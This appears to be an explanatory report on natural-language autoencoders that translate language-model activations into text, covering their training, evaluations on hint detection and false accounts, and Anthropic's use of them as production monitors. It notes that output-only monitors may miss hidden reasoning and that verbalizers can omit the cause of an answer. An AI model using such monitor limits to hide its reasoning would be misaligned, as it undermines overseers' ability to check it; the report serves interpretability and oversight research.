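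Every score improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLA got worse at revealing the period in which a book was written and the technique behind a mathematical answer. A team that used reconstruction to decide when to stop would have trained past the best point for these tasks.

Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones during a short final phase of training. This made the checkable claims considerably more accurate with little loss elsewhere. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, which made them less likely to be wrong. The judge could reward only claims it could check against the text, so the improvement may not extend to claims about the model's internal reasoning.

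Neither longer training nor any of their changes improved the misleading mark. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, and note that Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from NLAs on a similar task. Denamganaï's results suggest a different reason, because in a comparable test on two other models, the activations contained this information but the verbalizer left it out. A simple classifier trained on the activations could detect whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

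Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions help a judge reject false accounts of a conversation. The judge saw each true account alongside fluent versions in which one or two claims had been altered. The score works like the normalized simulatability gain, but the baseline is a judge with descriptions of the wrong conversations, because a judge might spot the true account from its style. The gain was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% when the same judge read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, which is roughly what the training rewards.

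### How far Anthropic relies on these tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. During an audit, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers, so they did not have to take the descriptions on trust.

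Anthropic now uses such tools more widely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only a model's output may miss problems. The company runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
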